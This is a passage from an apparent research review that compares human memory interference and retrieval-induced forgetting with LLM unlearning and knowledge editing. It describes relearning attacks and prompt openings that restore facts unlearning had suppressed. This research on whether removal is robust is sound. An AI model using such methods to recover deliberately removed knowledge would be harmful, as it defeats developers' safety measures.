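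The results from TOFU are harder to interpret, because its fictional authors share a profession and the questions about them are worded alike. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) measured the similarity in wording for questions that ask for a forgotten author's full name. On average, it was 0.45 with name questions about retained authors, but 0.23 with other questions about the same forgotten authors. Similar wording may therefore be part of the reason unlearning damaged knowledge of the retained authors in TOFU.

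The evidence conflicts with the strongest version of Chang and Lee's conclusion, that the damage comes from wording and not from relationships between topics or entities. They found the most damage when both wording and topic were shared, which suggests that both matter.

### Cue overload or repeated templates?

Cue overload seems a poor explanation for the damage to same-wording questions. "When was X born?" always uses the same relation as a cue, and a model links that relation to thousands of dates, but unlearning does not add more. Cue overload would also predict more damage to relations with many stored answers than to relations with few, which none of these studies tested.

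A better explanation is that unlearning trains the model repeatedly on the same question template. Suppose 25 forgotten questions share their wording but have different subjects. Each question's gradient has a part from the wording, which is the same for all 25, and a part from the subject. If the wording parts each have length 1, they add up to 25. If the subject parts each have length 3 and point in unrelated directions, they partly cancel and add up to only about 3 × √25 = 15. The wording part is therefore larger in the total even though it is smaller in each question, and the update also affects retained questions with the same wording.

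The lengths in this example are invented, but some evidence supports the explanation. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* reports that rewriting the questions to be forgotten in varied forms before unlearning substantially eased the trade-off between forgetting and retained performance. The rewritten questions still asked for the same facts, so the relation alone cannot have caused all the damage.

Exact wording cannot have caused all of the damage. When Chang and Lee paraphrased the test questions after unlearning, performance still fell most on the questions that had originally shared their wording with the forget set. Something that survives paraphrasing, such as the relation or the type of answer, must therefore cause part of the damage. Edits show a similar pattern, since most of the disturbance that Rizwan and colleagues measured also occurred when the wording differed.

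As further evidence, Chang and Lee report that gradients grew faster during unlearning for questions with the same wording. But a question's gradient tends to grow as the model gets worse at answering it, so this may only be another sign of the damage. The direction of the gradients would be more informative, since it determines whether a step on one question harms another.

The effect of shared wording is therefore better explained by training on repeated templates, plus some damage through the relation, than by cue overload. To separate the effects of template and relation, researchers could vary how many forgotten questions use each template, then test the same relation in new wording and a different relation in nearly the same wording (for example, "When was X married?" in place of "When was X born?").

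### Damage without a competing answer

An edit gives an old cue a new answer, as the experiments on retroactive interference did, but unlearning by gradient ascent only makes the old answer less probable. In the linear model that Dolgova and Stich analysed, neighbouring knowledge is damaged even though no new answer competes with the old one, so overlap between the target and its neighbours is enough to explain the damage.

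The closest idea in psychology is Melton and Irwin's second factor, the weakening of the old response. They proposed it to explain what happens while people learn a new response to the same cue, so it does not explain why answers to neighbouring cues get worse when there is nothing new to learn.

Gradient ascent on one answer raises the scores of the model's existing competing answers, because the probabilities of all possible answers must add up to 1. Suppose a model gives "Seattle" a probability of 80%, "Portland" 15% and "Tacoma" 5%. A step of size 1 to unlearn "Seattle", applied directly to the answers' scores, lowers the score of "Seattle" by 0.20 and raises "Portland" by 0.15 and "Tacoma" by 0.05. The strongest competitor gains most, even though it was never a training target. A similar question with an overlapping key receives the same changes on a smaller scale.

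Some unlearning methods do teach a new answer. One that Maini and colleagues tested trains the model to reply to questions it should forget with one of 100 versions of "I don't know". This is much like an edit that gives all those questions the same new answer, so retroactive interference fits this method better.

Unlearning can apparently damage neighbouring knowledge without teaching the model a competing answer. Chang and Lee tested two methods that teach the model to say it does not know and two, gradient ascent and NPO, that only suppress the old answer. Scores fell most on same-wording questions with both kinds of method. A new answer might still change how the model fails on neighbouring questions, for example by making it refuse instead of answering wrongly, but the scores do not distinguish these errors.

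Interference theory also does not easily explain the damage to distant topics. In people, studying unrelated material causes little additional forgetting. In Llama, gradient ascent raised the logarithm of perplexity on passages about other topics by more than half as much as on the forget sets. This looks more like general damage to the model than competition between particular memories.

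## Is a replaced or unlearned fact gone, or only outcompeted?

Psychologists checked whether a forgotten answer was still in memory by trying a different cue, letting people give both the old and new answers, or measuring how much faster people relearned the old one. Researchers can run the same tests on language models, and they can also train a comparison model on data that excludes the fact.

Most edited and unlearned models tested this way still retain some of the knowledge they seem to have lost. But some of the tests are weaker evidence than they appear, because the prompt contains the answer or differs from the original prompt in several ways at once.

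### Edits that fail when the prompt names the old answer

*Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* calls edits superficial when they pass the standard tests but fail when other text comes before the question. In one example, researchers edited Llama-3-8B-Instruct to replace Joe Biden with Donald Trump as US president. The edited model completed "The President of the United States is" with Trump, but it gave Biden when the prompt opened with "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?"

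The researchers tried three kinds of opening: a Wikipedia summary of the old answer, the old answer repeated several times, and a question like the one about Biden. The table shows results for CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Efficacy is the percentage of ordinary prompts on which the model ranked the new answer above the old one. The other columns show how often the old answer became the model's top answer again.

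| Method | Efficacy | After a summary | After repetition | After a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 100 | 49 | 31 | 29 |
| MEND | 98–100 | 35 | 34 | 34 |
| ROME | 100 | 55 | 62 | 38 |
| MEMIT | 100 | 53 | 40 | 37 |
| PMET | 95–100 | 70 | 67 | 39 |
| AlphaEdit | 100 | 73 | 68 | 35 |

These percentages overstate how often edits fail in general, because the researchers kept only cases in which a model edited with ROME, MEMIT or MEND had already returned to the old answer. They did not use PMET or AlphaEdit to select cases, yet these two methods failed most often after a summary or repetition, so the weakness is not limited to the three methods used for selection.

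A more serious problem is that the openings name the old answer. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues showed that even an unedited model is more likely to repeat an answer that the prompt has just stated. The edited model may therefore say "Biden" whether or not it still stores the old fact. The study did not control for this by putting a third name, one that was never the right answer, in the same position and counting how often the model repeated it.

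The researchers also copied internal activity from a run with the opening into a run without it, to find which parts of the model bring the old answer back. In the early layers, the opening weakened the new answer at the subject's last token but did not make the old answer more probable than the new one. That happened in later layers, where certain attention heads added the old answer at the final position. Switching off the most active of these heads in a Llama model edited with ROME lowered the old answer's average probability from 57% to 36% and raised the new answer's from 16% to 21%.

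This shows that the heads help produce the old answer, but not where they get it. ROME and MEMIT don't change the attention weights, so the heads could be drawing on a part of the old fact that survived the edit. They could also be copying the name from the prompt. In all three models and with both methods, the old answer still scored higher than the new one when the heads were switched off, so other parts of the network must contribute too.

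### A cue that does not contain the answer

*Rethinking Benign Relearning* reports a cleaner test with a different cue. Researchers used gradient ascent to make Llama-2-7B unlearn ten invented authors from TOFU, until it could no longer answer questions such as what the full name was of the author born in Kuwait City on a given date. When they then supplied the start of the answer, up to the name, the model gave the correct name about 90% of the time, even though the added words only repeated information from the question.

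A second model had unlearned the same facts from questions with more varied wording. Given the same opening words, it produced 30% of the names after 25 steps of unlearning and none after further steps. The opening words alone are therefore not enough to produce the names, so the first model must still have stored them. With only about ten names to recall, the percentages are rough, but the difference between the models is large.

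The model seems to have lost the tendency to respond more than the response itself, as Barnes and Underwood suspected happens in people. It could no longer begin an answer about an author's name, but it could still finish one that had already been started. Nearly all of these answers begin with the same stock phrase, so every step of unlearning trained the model against that phrase. The researchers found that the model's prediction error rose more on the stock phrase than on the names.

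Researchers can also look for signs of the old fact in a model's internal activity, without asking the model for it. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, Rupa and Andy (2026) trained a probe to distinguish passages a model had memorised, such as the start of a software licence, from rewritten versions it had not. The probe also worked on memorised passages it had not been trained on. In small models, a detectable trace remained after five unlearning methods, a weight edit, and training to imitate a model that had never memorised the text.

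Such a trace does not prove that the model can still recall the passage. When Rupa and Andy removed the direction that the probe relied on from one layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model, most of the trace at that layer disappeared, but the model still recited the passages almost as well as before. An untrained copy of the network produced a signal more than half as strong, so part of the signal comes from the network's design rather than from what it memorized. In *The Geometry of Ignorance*, Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026) found that patterns in an unlearned model's activity correlated with later recovery, but whether the correlation was positive or negative depended on the recovery test.

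### Savings in relearning

A relearning test is more informative when the new training data leave out the missing facts, because any fact that returns must already have been in the weights. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* compared two such sets of questions after unlearning had targeted some authors' full names. One set covered other information about those authors, such as their genre or awards. The other covered the full names of different authors.

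The table shows how many of the forgotten names the model gave correctly. The last column is for a model that had never learned about the forgotten authors but went through the same training.

| Relearning steps | Other questions about the same authors | Name questions about other authors | Never learned the authors, either set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| 23 | 0% | 80% | 0% |
| 35 | 0% | 70% | 0% |
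| 47 | 0% | 70% | 0% |

The comparison model's results show that the unlearned model didn't just infer the names from its new training, so it must have stored most of them all along.

The researchers conclude that recovery depends more on similar wording than on a shared topic. Practice with name questions restored the stock phrase that unlearning had suppressed, and the names came back with it. The zeros for the other set are harder to interpret because many of its questions give the author's name and ask for another fact, such as a birthplace, while the test gives the birthplace and asks for the name. McGovern treated these two directions as separate links, and practising one need not restore the other. The experiment shows that similar wording can be enough for recovery, but not that topic makes no difference.

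The paper also re-examines an earlier benchmark, BLUR, that had attributed recovery to the topic of the training text. BLUR's texts on the forgotten topic led to more training steps than its unrelated texts. When every text got the same number of steps, most of the on-topic texts' advantage disappeared. For a model that had unlearned Harry Potter, even mock-Latin filler worked about as well as text about the character. But the score measured how closely the wording matched the original model's answers, so part of the rise could come from a return to ordinary phrasing rather than recovered facts.

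Retraining a model on some of the facts it has unlearned can also restore others. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which Llama-3.1-8B unlearned the dates of twentieth-century events, was retrained on 80% of them and was tested on the remaining 20%. Unlearning with RMU had lowered accuracy from 68.4% to 33.0%. Retraining on the other dates raised it to 64.3%, recovering 88% of the lost accuracy. With the most resistant method tested, retraining raised accuracy only from 31.7% to 33.7%.

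If learning some of the dates had enabled a model to work out the others, the resistant model should have improved too. Wider damage does not explain the difference either, because the resistant model had lost about as much general knowledge as the RMU model. The dates could still be hidden in the resistant model in a way that this particular retraining did not reverse.

To explain the fast recovery, Xiao and colleagues examined the directions in which the model's activity varies across the forgotten facts. A few directions account for most of the variation, and many facts share them. Ordinary unlearning mainly changes activity along these directions. In a simplified model of training, the fraction of the change that relearning reverses in direction k is approximately

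1 − exp(−c σₖ² T)

where σₖ² is the amount of variation in that direction, T is the number of relearning steps and c is a constant. Suppose that cT is 3. A direction with a variation of 1 then recovers by 95%, while one with a variation of 0.01 recovers by only 3%. Relearning a few facts can therefore undo a change that affected all of them, and changes specific to one fact last longer.

### Forecasting how much will return

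If the old fact is still present alongside what the model now says, researchers might be able to predict its recovery before any relearning. Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Measure, Don't Optimize*, tested this on 398 models that had unlearned TOFU authors with one of eight methods. They asked each model questions about a forgotten author without naming the author, and estimated which words the activity in its middle and later layers would lead to after the remaining layers. They counted an author as accessible if part of the name was among the ten strongest words, excluding questions where the model actually gave the name.

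The score places each unlearned model between the original model, at 1, and a comparison model that never saw the authors, at 0:

accessibility = (A − A₀) / (A₁ − A₀)

Here A is the share of questions for which the name was accessible in the unlearned model, A₀ is the share in the comparison model and A₁ is the share in the original. If the shares were 48%, 20% and 60%, accessibility would be (48 − 20)/(60 − 20), or 0.7. The median across the 398 models was 0.69, and 85% scored above the comparison model. The median was 1.00 for a method that trains the model to answer "I don't know", 0.88 for RMU and 0.00 for NPO.

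Song and colleagues then retrained some of these models on some of the forgotten authors and tested them on others. They subtracted the comparison model's gains from the same training. Models with higher accessibility tended to recover more facts, with a rank correlation of 0.35. The correlation was 0.45 among models unlearned by the same method, and 0.71 when the researchers looked for words from the answers as well as names. More accessible models also tended to need fewer training steps to recover (correlation −0.70).

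The forecast was weakest among models that had passed the forgetting test, which is where developers would need it most. The correlation there was only 0.18. The researchers also could not use accessibility to tell which individual facts would return. It scored between 0.50 and 0.56, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

They suggest that unlearning often blocks a route that many facts share, and that retraining on a few facts reopens it for the rest. This fits the experiments with author names and event dates. It would also explain why we can learn something about the whole model from accessibility, but almost nothing about a single fact.

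A low accessibility score can also be misleading. When Song and colleagues trained models directly to lower the score, it fell from 0.67 to 0.55, but the share of old facts that came back rose from 28% to 39%. The training had apparently made the old facts harder to detect with this measurement without removing them.

### Are well-connected facts harder to remove?

In ACT-R, the links around a fact affect how easily a person recalls it, which suggests another way to predict recovery. In *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, Shah, Hu and Le (2026) tested whether such links predict what a model recalls after unlearning.

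The researchers built two networks of names. One linked 1,296 characters, places and other items that appear together in chapters of the Harry Potter novels. The other linked 1,550 people and topics mentioned together in Wikipedia articles about US senators from 2000 to 2010. They wrote or collected 300 prompts for each subject, then had GPT-4 rewrite each prompt in three ways, with an emotional appeal, a logical argument or a claim of authority. They gave all 1,200 prompts per subject to four models with 2.7 to 13 billion parameters, before and after two kinds of unlearning.

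Their measure of entanglement describes the prompt, not the model's weights:

entanglement = the sum, over all names in the prompt, of (number of mentions) × 0.85^(number of links to the nearest central name)

A prompt that mentions Harry Potter once scores 1. Adding one mention of a character two links away from any central name raises the score by 0.72. The score therefore depends heavily on how many names the prompt contains. One of the paper's examples scores 71.2, which would take at least 72 mentions under this formula, so the actual calculation may have been different.

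Before unlearning, the models recalled more facts when entanglement was higher, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.51. After retraining on generic substitutes, the method of Eldan and Russinovich, the correlations weakened to 0.16 to 0.33. After gradient ascent with a penalty for drifting on the retain set, they were negative for both subjects and all four models, ranging from −0.14 to −0.25.

The result before unlearning goes against a simple fan effect. Under ACT-R's fan rule, a central name such as Harry Potter should be a poor cue for any one fact because it is linked to many facts. But the experiment did not isolate the effect of fan. Central names also appear more often in training text, which strengthens the facts about them, and a prompt with more names gives the model more cues.

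Shah and colleagues argue that generic substitutes hide the answer but leave the routes to it intact, whereas gradient ascent damages weights that well-connected facts share. The geometry of training also predicts the second pattern, because a fact that overlaps with many others in the forget set is pushed by the updates for each of them. Frequency could have the same effect, since common names appear in more of the forgotten text. The reversed correlation is also weak, since entanglement alone would account for about 2% to 6% of the variation in recall.

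The evidence about generic substitutes is also limited because, in the largest model, this method lowered recall of facts about senators only from 55.5% to 50.6%. Unlearning that removes so little would probably leave the original correlation mostly in place.

### Does the rewriting experiment prove the cause?

To test whether entanglement itself changes recall, Shah and colleagues selected 100 low-scoring and 100 high-scoring prompts for each subject. They had a language model rewrite the prompts to raise or lower the score, and checked that the meaning stayed similar. The table gives the average recall before and after rewriting.

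| Prompts | After generic substitutes | After gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|
| Low entanglement, rewritten to be high | 0.11 → 0.69 | 0.13 → 0.04 |
| High entanglement, rewritten to be low | 0.74 → 0.12 | 0.37 → 0.62 |

All four changes are in the direction the correlations predict, and the paper treats this as its central evidence for a causal effect. But the rewrites also changed how much information the prompts gave. One original prompt says that Hermione cast a spell to protect her friends. The new version names the spell, two companions, a location and the battle, so it contains the answer if the missing fact was the spell's name. A rewrite in the opposite direction replaced four named students in the Room of Requirement with "several students" in a hidden room, which removed most of the cues.

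The scoring could also reward a model for repeating true details from a longer prompt, even if it recalls nothing. Under the published instructions, the judges see only the model's response, not the question or a correct answer, and estimate how much of it is factual.

The changes are also too large for entanglement to explain. After generic substitutes, the increase from 0.11 to 0.69 is a change of 2.9 in log-odds. The paper's regression gives an effect of 0.27 per unit of entanglement, so the rewrites would have had to raise entanglement by about 11 units. After gradient ascent, the fall from 0.13 to 0.04 is a change of 1.3 in log-odds. The regression gives an effect of 0.57 per unit in the other direction, so a rise of about 2 units would be enough. These two estimates should roughly agree, because entanglement depends only on the prompt and the rewrites were the same in both cases. Even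 allowing for the averaging in the table, the rewrites must have changed something else that affects the results.

After gradient ascent and before any rewriting, models recalled more from the highly entangled prompts (0.37) than from the others (0.13). This is a further problem because the correlation was supposed to be negative.

Prompts that claimed authority do not fit either. After gradient ascent, they raised recall by 5 to 17 percentage points over the original prompts in every model and for both subjects, although they had the highest average entanglement and so should have reduced it. Entanglement and recall were negatively correlated among prompts of the same style, but a prompt's style evidently had a separate and stronger effect.

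The correlations may still be useful for prediction. Shah and colleagues used entanglement, the unlearning method, the model's size and the style of the prompt to predict which facts models would recall. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing, their predictions scored 0.80 to 0.83 on new prompts about the same subjects. Their simplest prediction model scored 0.65 to 0.69 when they trained it on one subject and tested it on the other. Some of this success must come from information about which method and model produced the answer.

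A better causal test would leave the prompts unchanged and vary how many links each fact has during training. Researchers could teach a model invented facts with many or few links, repeat each fact equally often, and then unlearn them all. To keep rewriting prompts instead, they could add the same number of names each time and vary only how central the names are.

### Competition or loss?

Methods that teach a new response look most like competition. In the TOFU experiments of *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, models trained to refuse or say "I don't know" stopped giving the names sooner than models trained with gradient ascent or NPO. They also recovered the names faster, and almost completely, once they were trained on similar questions. One exception is a refusal-based case, reported by Song and colleagues, in which only 2% of facts came back. Retraining on generic substitutes also teaches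 new responses, but there is weaker evidence that the old ones survive. Superficial edits fit the same pattern only if the old answer comes from the weights and not from the prompt.

Gradient ascent and RMU can produce shallow or deep unlearning, depending on how developers apply them. Song and colleagues compared versions of each method that an independent test had classed as shallow or deep. The test transfers internal activity between models to estimate how thoroughly the knowledge was removed.

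| Method | Facts recovered, shallow version | Facts recovered, deep version |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent with retain-set training | 80% | 2.5% |
| RMU | 69.5% | 0% |

The deep versions are the most likely to actually erase a fact. Gradient ascent doesn't train the model on a replacement answer, so when it does remove a fact, the result is closer to what psychologists call unlearning than to McGeoch's competition between responses.

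The shallow versions do not fit McGeoch's theory well either. If two responses compete at one cue, practising a different cue should not change which response is produced. But in these models, training on some forgotten facts brought back many others. This looks more like McGovern's proposed third link, from the general setting to the responses, because a whole set of answers can become unavailable and return together. The shared directions that Xiao and colleagues identified explain the same pattern without reference to human memory.

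If a model relearns removed facts faster than a comparison model that never learned them, this shows that something survived, but not whether the facts were outcompeted or partly weakened. It also doesn't show that every fact survived, since forecasts for individual facts were close to guessing.

Slow relearning proves even less, because its speed depends on the training data. In the experiment with author names, training the unlearned model on questions about different authors brought back 70% of the names. Training it on questions about the same authors brought back none, so the model would have seemed to have lost every name if the researchers had tried only those questions.

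## Do transformers show retrieval-induced forgetting?

Retraining some unlearned models on a few forgotten facts brought back others from the same group. In people, recalling part of a group often does the opposite, making the rest harder to recall later. If this retrieval-induced forgetting also occurred in transformers, further training on the capitals of Chile and Peru could weaken a model's knowledge of other capitals, even though none of the facts had changed.

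Language models show a similar effect among items in a prompt. For facts stored in the weights, the most relevant evidence is a control that Kaplan and colleagues ran. It found no large loss, but it could easily have missed an effect as strong as the one in people.

### The retrieval-practice experiment

The standard experiment comes from Anderson, Bjork and Bjork (1994), in *Remembering Can Cause Forgetting*. (This is Michael Anderson, whereas John Anderson discovered the fan effect.) In the first version, 36 students went through four steps:

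1. They studied 48 pairs of a category and one of its members, such as "Fruit Orange", for five seconds each. The pairs covered eight categories with six members each.
2. They practised recalling three members from each of four categories. A hint such as "Fruit Or___" showed which word to recall, and each word came up three times.
3. They worked on unrelated reasoning problems for 20 minutes.
4. In a surprise test, they saw each category name and had 30 seconds to recall all its members.

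The practice divides the words into three types. If a student practises "orange" but not "banana", "orange" is a practised item and "banana" is an unpractised relative. If the student practises no trees, "hickory" is a baseline item. The researchers rotated the words among students so that every word served in every role.

The baseline shows how much people recall from a category without any practice. In an experiment from *Semantic integration as a boundary condition on inhibitory processes in episodic retrieval* (Goodmon and Anderson, 2011), people recalled 81% of the practised items, 68% of the baseline items and 55% of the unpractised relatives. Practice therefore raised recall of the practised items by 13 percentage points and lowered recall of their relatives by the same amount. Without the baseline, the experiment would have shown only a 26-point gap, with no way to separate the benefit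 from the harm.

In the 1994 experiment, students recalled 73.6% of the practised words, 48.4% of the baseline words and 37.5% of the unpractised words from practised categories. They tended to recall the practised words first, which could have interfered with recalling the others during the test. A second experiment therefore gave the first two letters of each word and fixed the order of the questions. When typical members of a category were tested before the practised words, students still recalled fewer of them, 77.8% against 85.4% for the baseline.

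*Forgetting as a Consequence of Retrieval* (Murayama, Miyatsu and colleagues, 2014) cites studies that found the effect beyond word lists, in text passages, factual statements and general knowledge. General knowledge is the closest human parallel to what a model stores in its weights. In *The Role of Inhibitory Control in Forgetting Semantic Knowledge* (2004), people produced up to eight items for a cue from what they already knew, without studying a list first. A free-association test then checked whether another item linked to that cue still came to mind.

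### Three explanations

According to the inhibition account, "banana" also comes to mind when a person tries to recall "orange". The person suppresses "banana" to reach the right word, which weakens their memory of it.

The blocking account follows McGeoch's theory of competing responses. Practice strengthens the link from "fruit" to "orange", and "orange" then interferes when the person tries to recall other fruits, although the memory of "banana" is as strong as before.

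Jonker and two colleagues proposed the context account in 2013, arguing that practising recall changes a person's mental context. On this account, seeing "fruit" during the test brings back the context of the practice phase, where "banana" never appeared, while "tree" brings back that of the study phase, which included every tree.

Bäuml and Kliegl (2017), in *Retrieval-Induced Remembering and Forgetting*, compare what the accounts predict:

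| Test | Inhibition | Blocking | Change of context |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new cue, such as "yellow" for "banana" | Forgetting | No forgetting | No forgetting |
| Restudying "orange" instead of recalling it | No forgetting | Forgetting, if restudy strengthens the link to "fruit" | Forgetting only if the context changes before restudy |
| Strong and weak competitors | Strong ones suffer more | No extra harm to strong ones | No obvious reason for a difference |

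Many versions of the blocking account use a ratio rule:

P(recalling banana, given "fruit") = strength of banana / total strength of all fruits

Suppose six fruits each have a strength of 1, so "banana" has a probability of 1/6, or 17%. If practice doubles the strength of three other fruits, the total rises from 6 to 9 and the probability of "banana" falls to 11%. Every unpractised fruit loses a third of its probability, and they would all lose the same proportion even if their initial strengths differed.

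In Anderson and colleagues' first experiment, by contrast, typical members of a category lost 28% of their baseline recall and unusual members lost 15%. A third experiment mixed the two kinds in one category. Typical members lost about 9.5 points whether the practised words were typical or unusual, while unusual members lost nothing. This supports inhibition, because a word that comes to mind easily needs more suppression. However, *Interactive Influence of Item Competitive Strength and Inhibition Ability on Retrieval‐Induced Forgetting* (2025) reports reliable forgetting for competitors of medium strength but not, overall, for strong ones.

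Several studies have also found forgetting with new cues. One objection is that people who see "yellow" may silently think of "fruit", which would let "orange" block "banana". Weller and colleagues tested this in 2013 by briefly showing the category name after the new cue. If blocking caused the forgetting, this should have increased it, but forgetting decreased.

### Is strengthening enough?

Restudying words usually doesn't harm memory for related words, even when it strengthens the restudied words as much as recalling them does. In an older example from 1966, DaPolito used the A-B, A-C design and showed people the first pair either once or three times. The extra presentations raised recall of the first answer from 49% to 82%, while recall of the second answer stayed about the same, at 30% and 32%.

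Forgetting can also occur when practice strengthens nothing, apparently because the attempt to recall something is enough to cause it. *What Do We Really Know about Cognitive Inhibition?* (2015) describes a test in which some practice cues, like "Fruit Wo___", had no right answer. The 86 participants later recalled 68.8% of the related items and 79.2% of the baseline items. With cues that people could answer, the figures were 68.5% and 76.7%.

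Raaijmakers and Jakab disagreed in a 2013 critique, arguing that blocking could explain the forgetting without inhibition. They thought restudying a word might strengthen the memory of it without strengthening its link to the category. In an earlier experiment, they had shown people a word and asked them to recall its category. This strengthens the link, but the other members of the category do not compete, so there should be nothing to suppress. People still became worse at recalling those other members. Verde found the same in 2013 when people rated how pleasant a word was while looking at its category name.

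Later experiments separated the two explanations by changing the final test. Recalling the category and rating pleasantness made related words harder to recall but no harder to recognise, whereas ordinary retrieval practice impaired both. Bäuml and Kliegl therefore favour combining the two explanations: people suppress competitors during practice, and stronger words also block weaker ones during a recall test.

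The evidence on context is mixed. Jonker and colleagues found that restudy caused forgetting if they first changed people's mental context. Buchli, Storm and Bjork (2016), in *Explaining retrieval-induced forgetting*, concluded that such a change is not sufficient to cause forgetting. In a 2017 experiment by Rupprecht and Bäuml, restudy after a context change reduced recall of related items but not recognition of them.

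The meta-analysis by Murayama and colleagues combined 512 samples from 143 papers. The results largely supported inhibition, though some were hard to reconcile with it, and the pattern often depended on the kind of test. Benjamin Storm, one of the four authors, had already argued for inhibition. The analysis covers only work published before August 2012, so it predates most experiments that separated recall from recognition.

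### Learning rules that weaken competitors

In 2007 Kenneth Norman, Ehren Newman and Greg Detre published a neural network model in which competing memories weaken as part of ordinary learning, without deliberate inhibition. While the network recalls a memory, it repeatedly raises and lowers a signal that limits how many units can be active. When the limit tightens, the weaker parts of the target memory drop out, and learning strengthens them. When the limit loosens, competing memories become partly active, and learning weakens the connections among their units.

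In this model, forgetting is therefore greatest for competing memories that come close to being retrieved, and memories that never become active are unaffected. The forgetting can also appear with a new cue, because it affects connections within the competing memory. Many supporters of inhibition attribute inhibition to control by the frontal lobes, but Murayama and colleagues note that this model allows it to occur in the medial temporal lobe, a region involved in forming memories.

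In *An associative learning account for retrieval-induced forgetting*, Hiatt and Jones explain the effect within ACT-R/E, a version of ACT-R. As the link from a cue to a studied word grows stronger, the cue's links to other words weaken. If only those links change, a new cue should still retrieve the other words.

Training a language model on one answer also makes competing answers less likely. Suppose a model completes "One kind of fruit is the" with "orange" 50% of the time, "banana" 40% and "guava" 10%. A training step of size 1 on "orange", applied directly to the answers' scores, raises the score of "orange" by 0.5 and lowers the scores of "banana" by 0.4 and "guava" by 0.1. The new probabilities are about 70%, 23% and 8%. "Banana", the stronger competitor, loses 43% of its probability, while "guava" loses 24%.

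The strong competitor loses more, as in the experiments by Anderson and colleagues, even though the calculation contains no separate process of inhibition. If "orange" had only become stronger, both competitors would have lost the same share, as under the ratio rule. So finding that strong competitors lose more in a transformer would not show that it inhibits memories the way people might.

Human restudy is also a poor match for this kind of training. A person can reread "Fruit Orange" without thinking of another fruit, but a model in training assigns a probability to every next token, and the training step then pushes the wrong tokens down in proportion to their probability. So even repeating a fact involves some of the competition that the inhibition account attributes to recall.

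This competition weakens as the model becomes more certain. If it already completes "The capital of Chile is" with "Santiago" 99% of the time, another training step on that sentence changes the model very little, and the answer about Peru should change even less. Retrieval-induced forgetting in the weights should therefore be easiest to find among facts a model has only partly learned.

### When practice helps the rest

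Recalling some items can also help people recall the others. Goodmon and Anderson found strong forgetting when the practised and unpractised words had few associations with each other, but none when they had many. *Semantic integration* refers to these existing links in meaning, such as those between two animals that people often think of together. In a transformer, related facts might likewise support each other if training on one also moves the model's answer about the other in the right direction.

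Practising some items can even improve recall of related items that were not practised. In *Effects of Selective Retrieval Practice on Older Adults* (2025), young adults recalled 57% of the unpractised related items and 47% of the baseline items, though the evidence for this gain was weak. Older adults showed the usual forgetting, recalling 29% of the related items and 39% of the baseline items.

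Bäuml and Kliegl describe a more systematic reversal. When people could still easily return to the mental context in which they had studied a list, recalling some of the words impaired recall of the others. Recalling some words instead improved recall of the others if the experimenters had told people to forget the list, had them do an imagination task that changed their mental context, or waited 48 hours. The first words recalled apparently helped people return to the study context.

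The recovery of unlearned facts looks similar. In the experiment by Xiao and colleagues, unlearning made a whole group of dates hard to retrieve, and retraining on some of them restored most of the lost accuracy on the others. When a group is already easy to retrieve, the same kind of training might fail to improve accuracy on the others, or even lower it. A test of retrieval-induced forgetting should therefore use facts that no one has tried to remove.

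The forgetting also tends to fade in people. Many studies found it after a few minutes but not after 24 hours, largely because people had forgotten more of the baseline items by then. Storm, Bjork and Bjork (2012) still found it after a week, but not if people saw the unpractised items again between rounds of practice.

### Practice within a prompt

Researchers can reproduce parts of the human experiment in a conversation, without training the model. In *Retrieval-Induced Forgetting in LLMs* (ICML 2026), Li and Wang gave models several related items and had them elaborate on one. Recall of the other items then fell by 11.2 percentage points in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5 and by 24.9 points in the 72-billion-parameter version.

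A prompt to list every item by name, given after the elaboration, recovered 100% of the lost recall in the smaller model and 98% in the larger one. When the same prompt came before the elaboration, it recovered only half as much in the smaller model and slightly lowered recall in the larger one. The prompt's wording was identical, so its position must have caused the difference.

To find out why, Li and Wang measured attention in the model's later layers. After the listing prompt, attention to the original items fell to 42% of its normal level, even though recall had improved. They infer that the model reads the items from the new list and that the originals remain suppressed. In a standard language model, later text cannot change the vectors of earlier items, so suppression here can only mean that the model uses them less.

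When they prevented the model from attending to the elaboration, recall became worse. It should have recovered if the elaboration had simply been blocking it. This is limited evidence against blocking, though, because hiding part of a conversation may disrupt a model in other ways.

Elaborating on an item also differs from trying to recall it. According to the inhibition account, people forget competing items only if those items come to mind during the attempt at recall. To match the human effect fully, the model should also show more forgetting for items in the same group than for unrelated items elsewhere in the prompt.

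Capuano, Boschert and Kaup (2025), in *Negation-Induced Forgetting in LLMs*, tested language models for a related effect. People who correctly deny a false statement about an event later remember the event less well than people who correctly confirm a true one. The researchers gave models a 62-sentence story about two students. The models judged statements about it, did a short coding task and then recalled as much of the story as they could.

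ChatGPT-3.5 recalled less of the information it had denied than of the information it had affirmed. The difference was marginal in GPT-4o-mini and absent in Llama-3-70B. The two later models made so few memory errors that a small effect would have been hard to see.

This loss affects the information that the model has just judged, whereas retrieval-induced forgetting affects related information that was not practised. The models never had to judge some of the sentences, and Llama-3-70B recalled these less well than the others. But judging a sentence may have helped the model to recall it. The experiment had no unpractised second story for comparison, so it cannot show whether recall of the unjudged sentences got worse.

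### Practice in the weights

Answering a question does not change a transformer's weights, so the human experiment has no literal equivalent there. However often a model names the capital of Chile in separate conversations, it still stores the capital of Peru exactly as before. The nearest equivalent is to train the model on some facts it already knows and test it on others from the same group.

Kaplan and colleagues ran such a test as a control for their fine-tuning experiments. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B only on known facts and tested it on other known facts with the same relations. At the end of training, the model correctly answered 95.8% of questions about these held-out facts, compared with 78.0% when the training data also included unknown facts.

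This result counts against a large effect, but the control was not designed to measure retrieval-induced forgetting. All the held-out facts had relations that also appeared in the training data, so they were all unpractised relatives of the trained facts. The experiment had no baseline of known facts whose relations were absent from training.

The training also taught the model the format of the questions, and without that baseline, the resulting gain could have hidden a loss from competition. Suppose learning the format raised accuracy by 4 points on every relation, while competition lowered it by 2 points on the relations in the training data. The held-out facts from those relations would then show a net gain of 2 points.

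The final score was so high that, even if the missing baseline were 100%, practice could have lowered accuracy on the relatives by at most 4.2 points. That is much less than the 13 points in Goodmon and Anderson's example.

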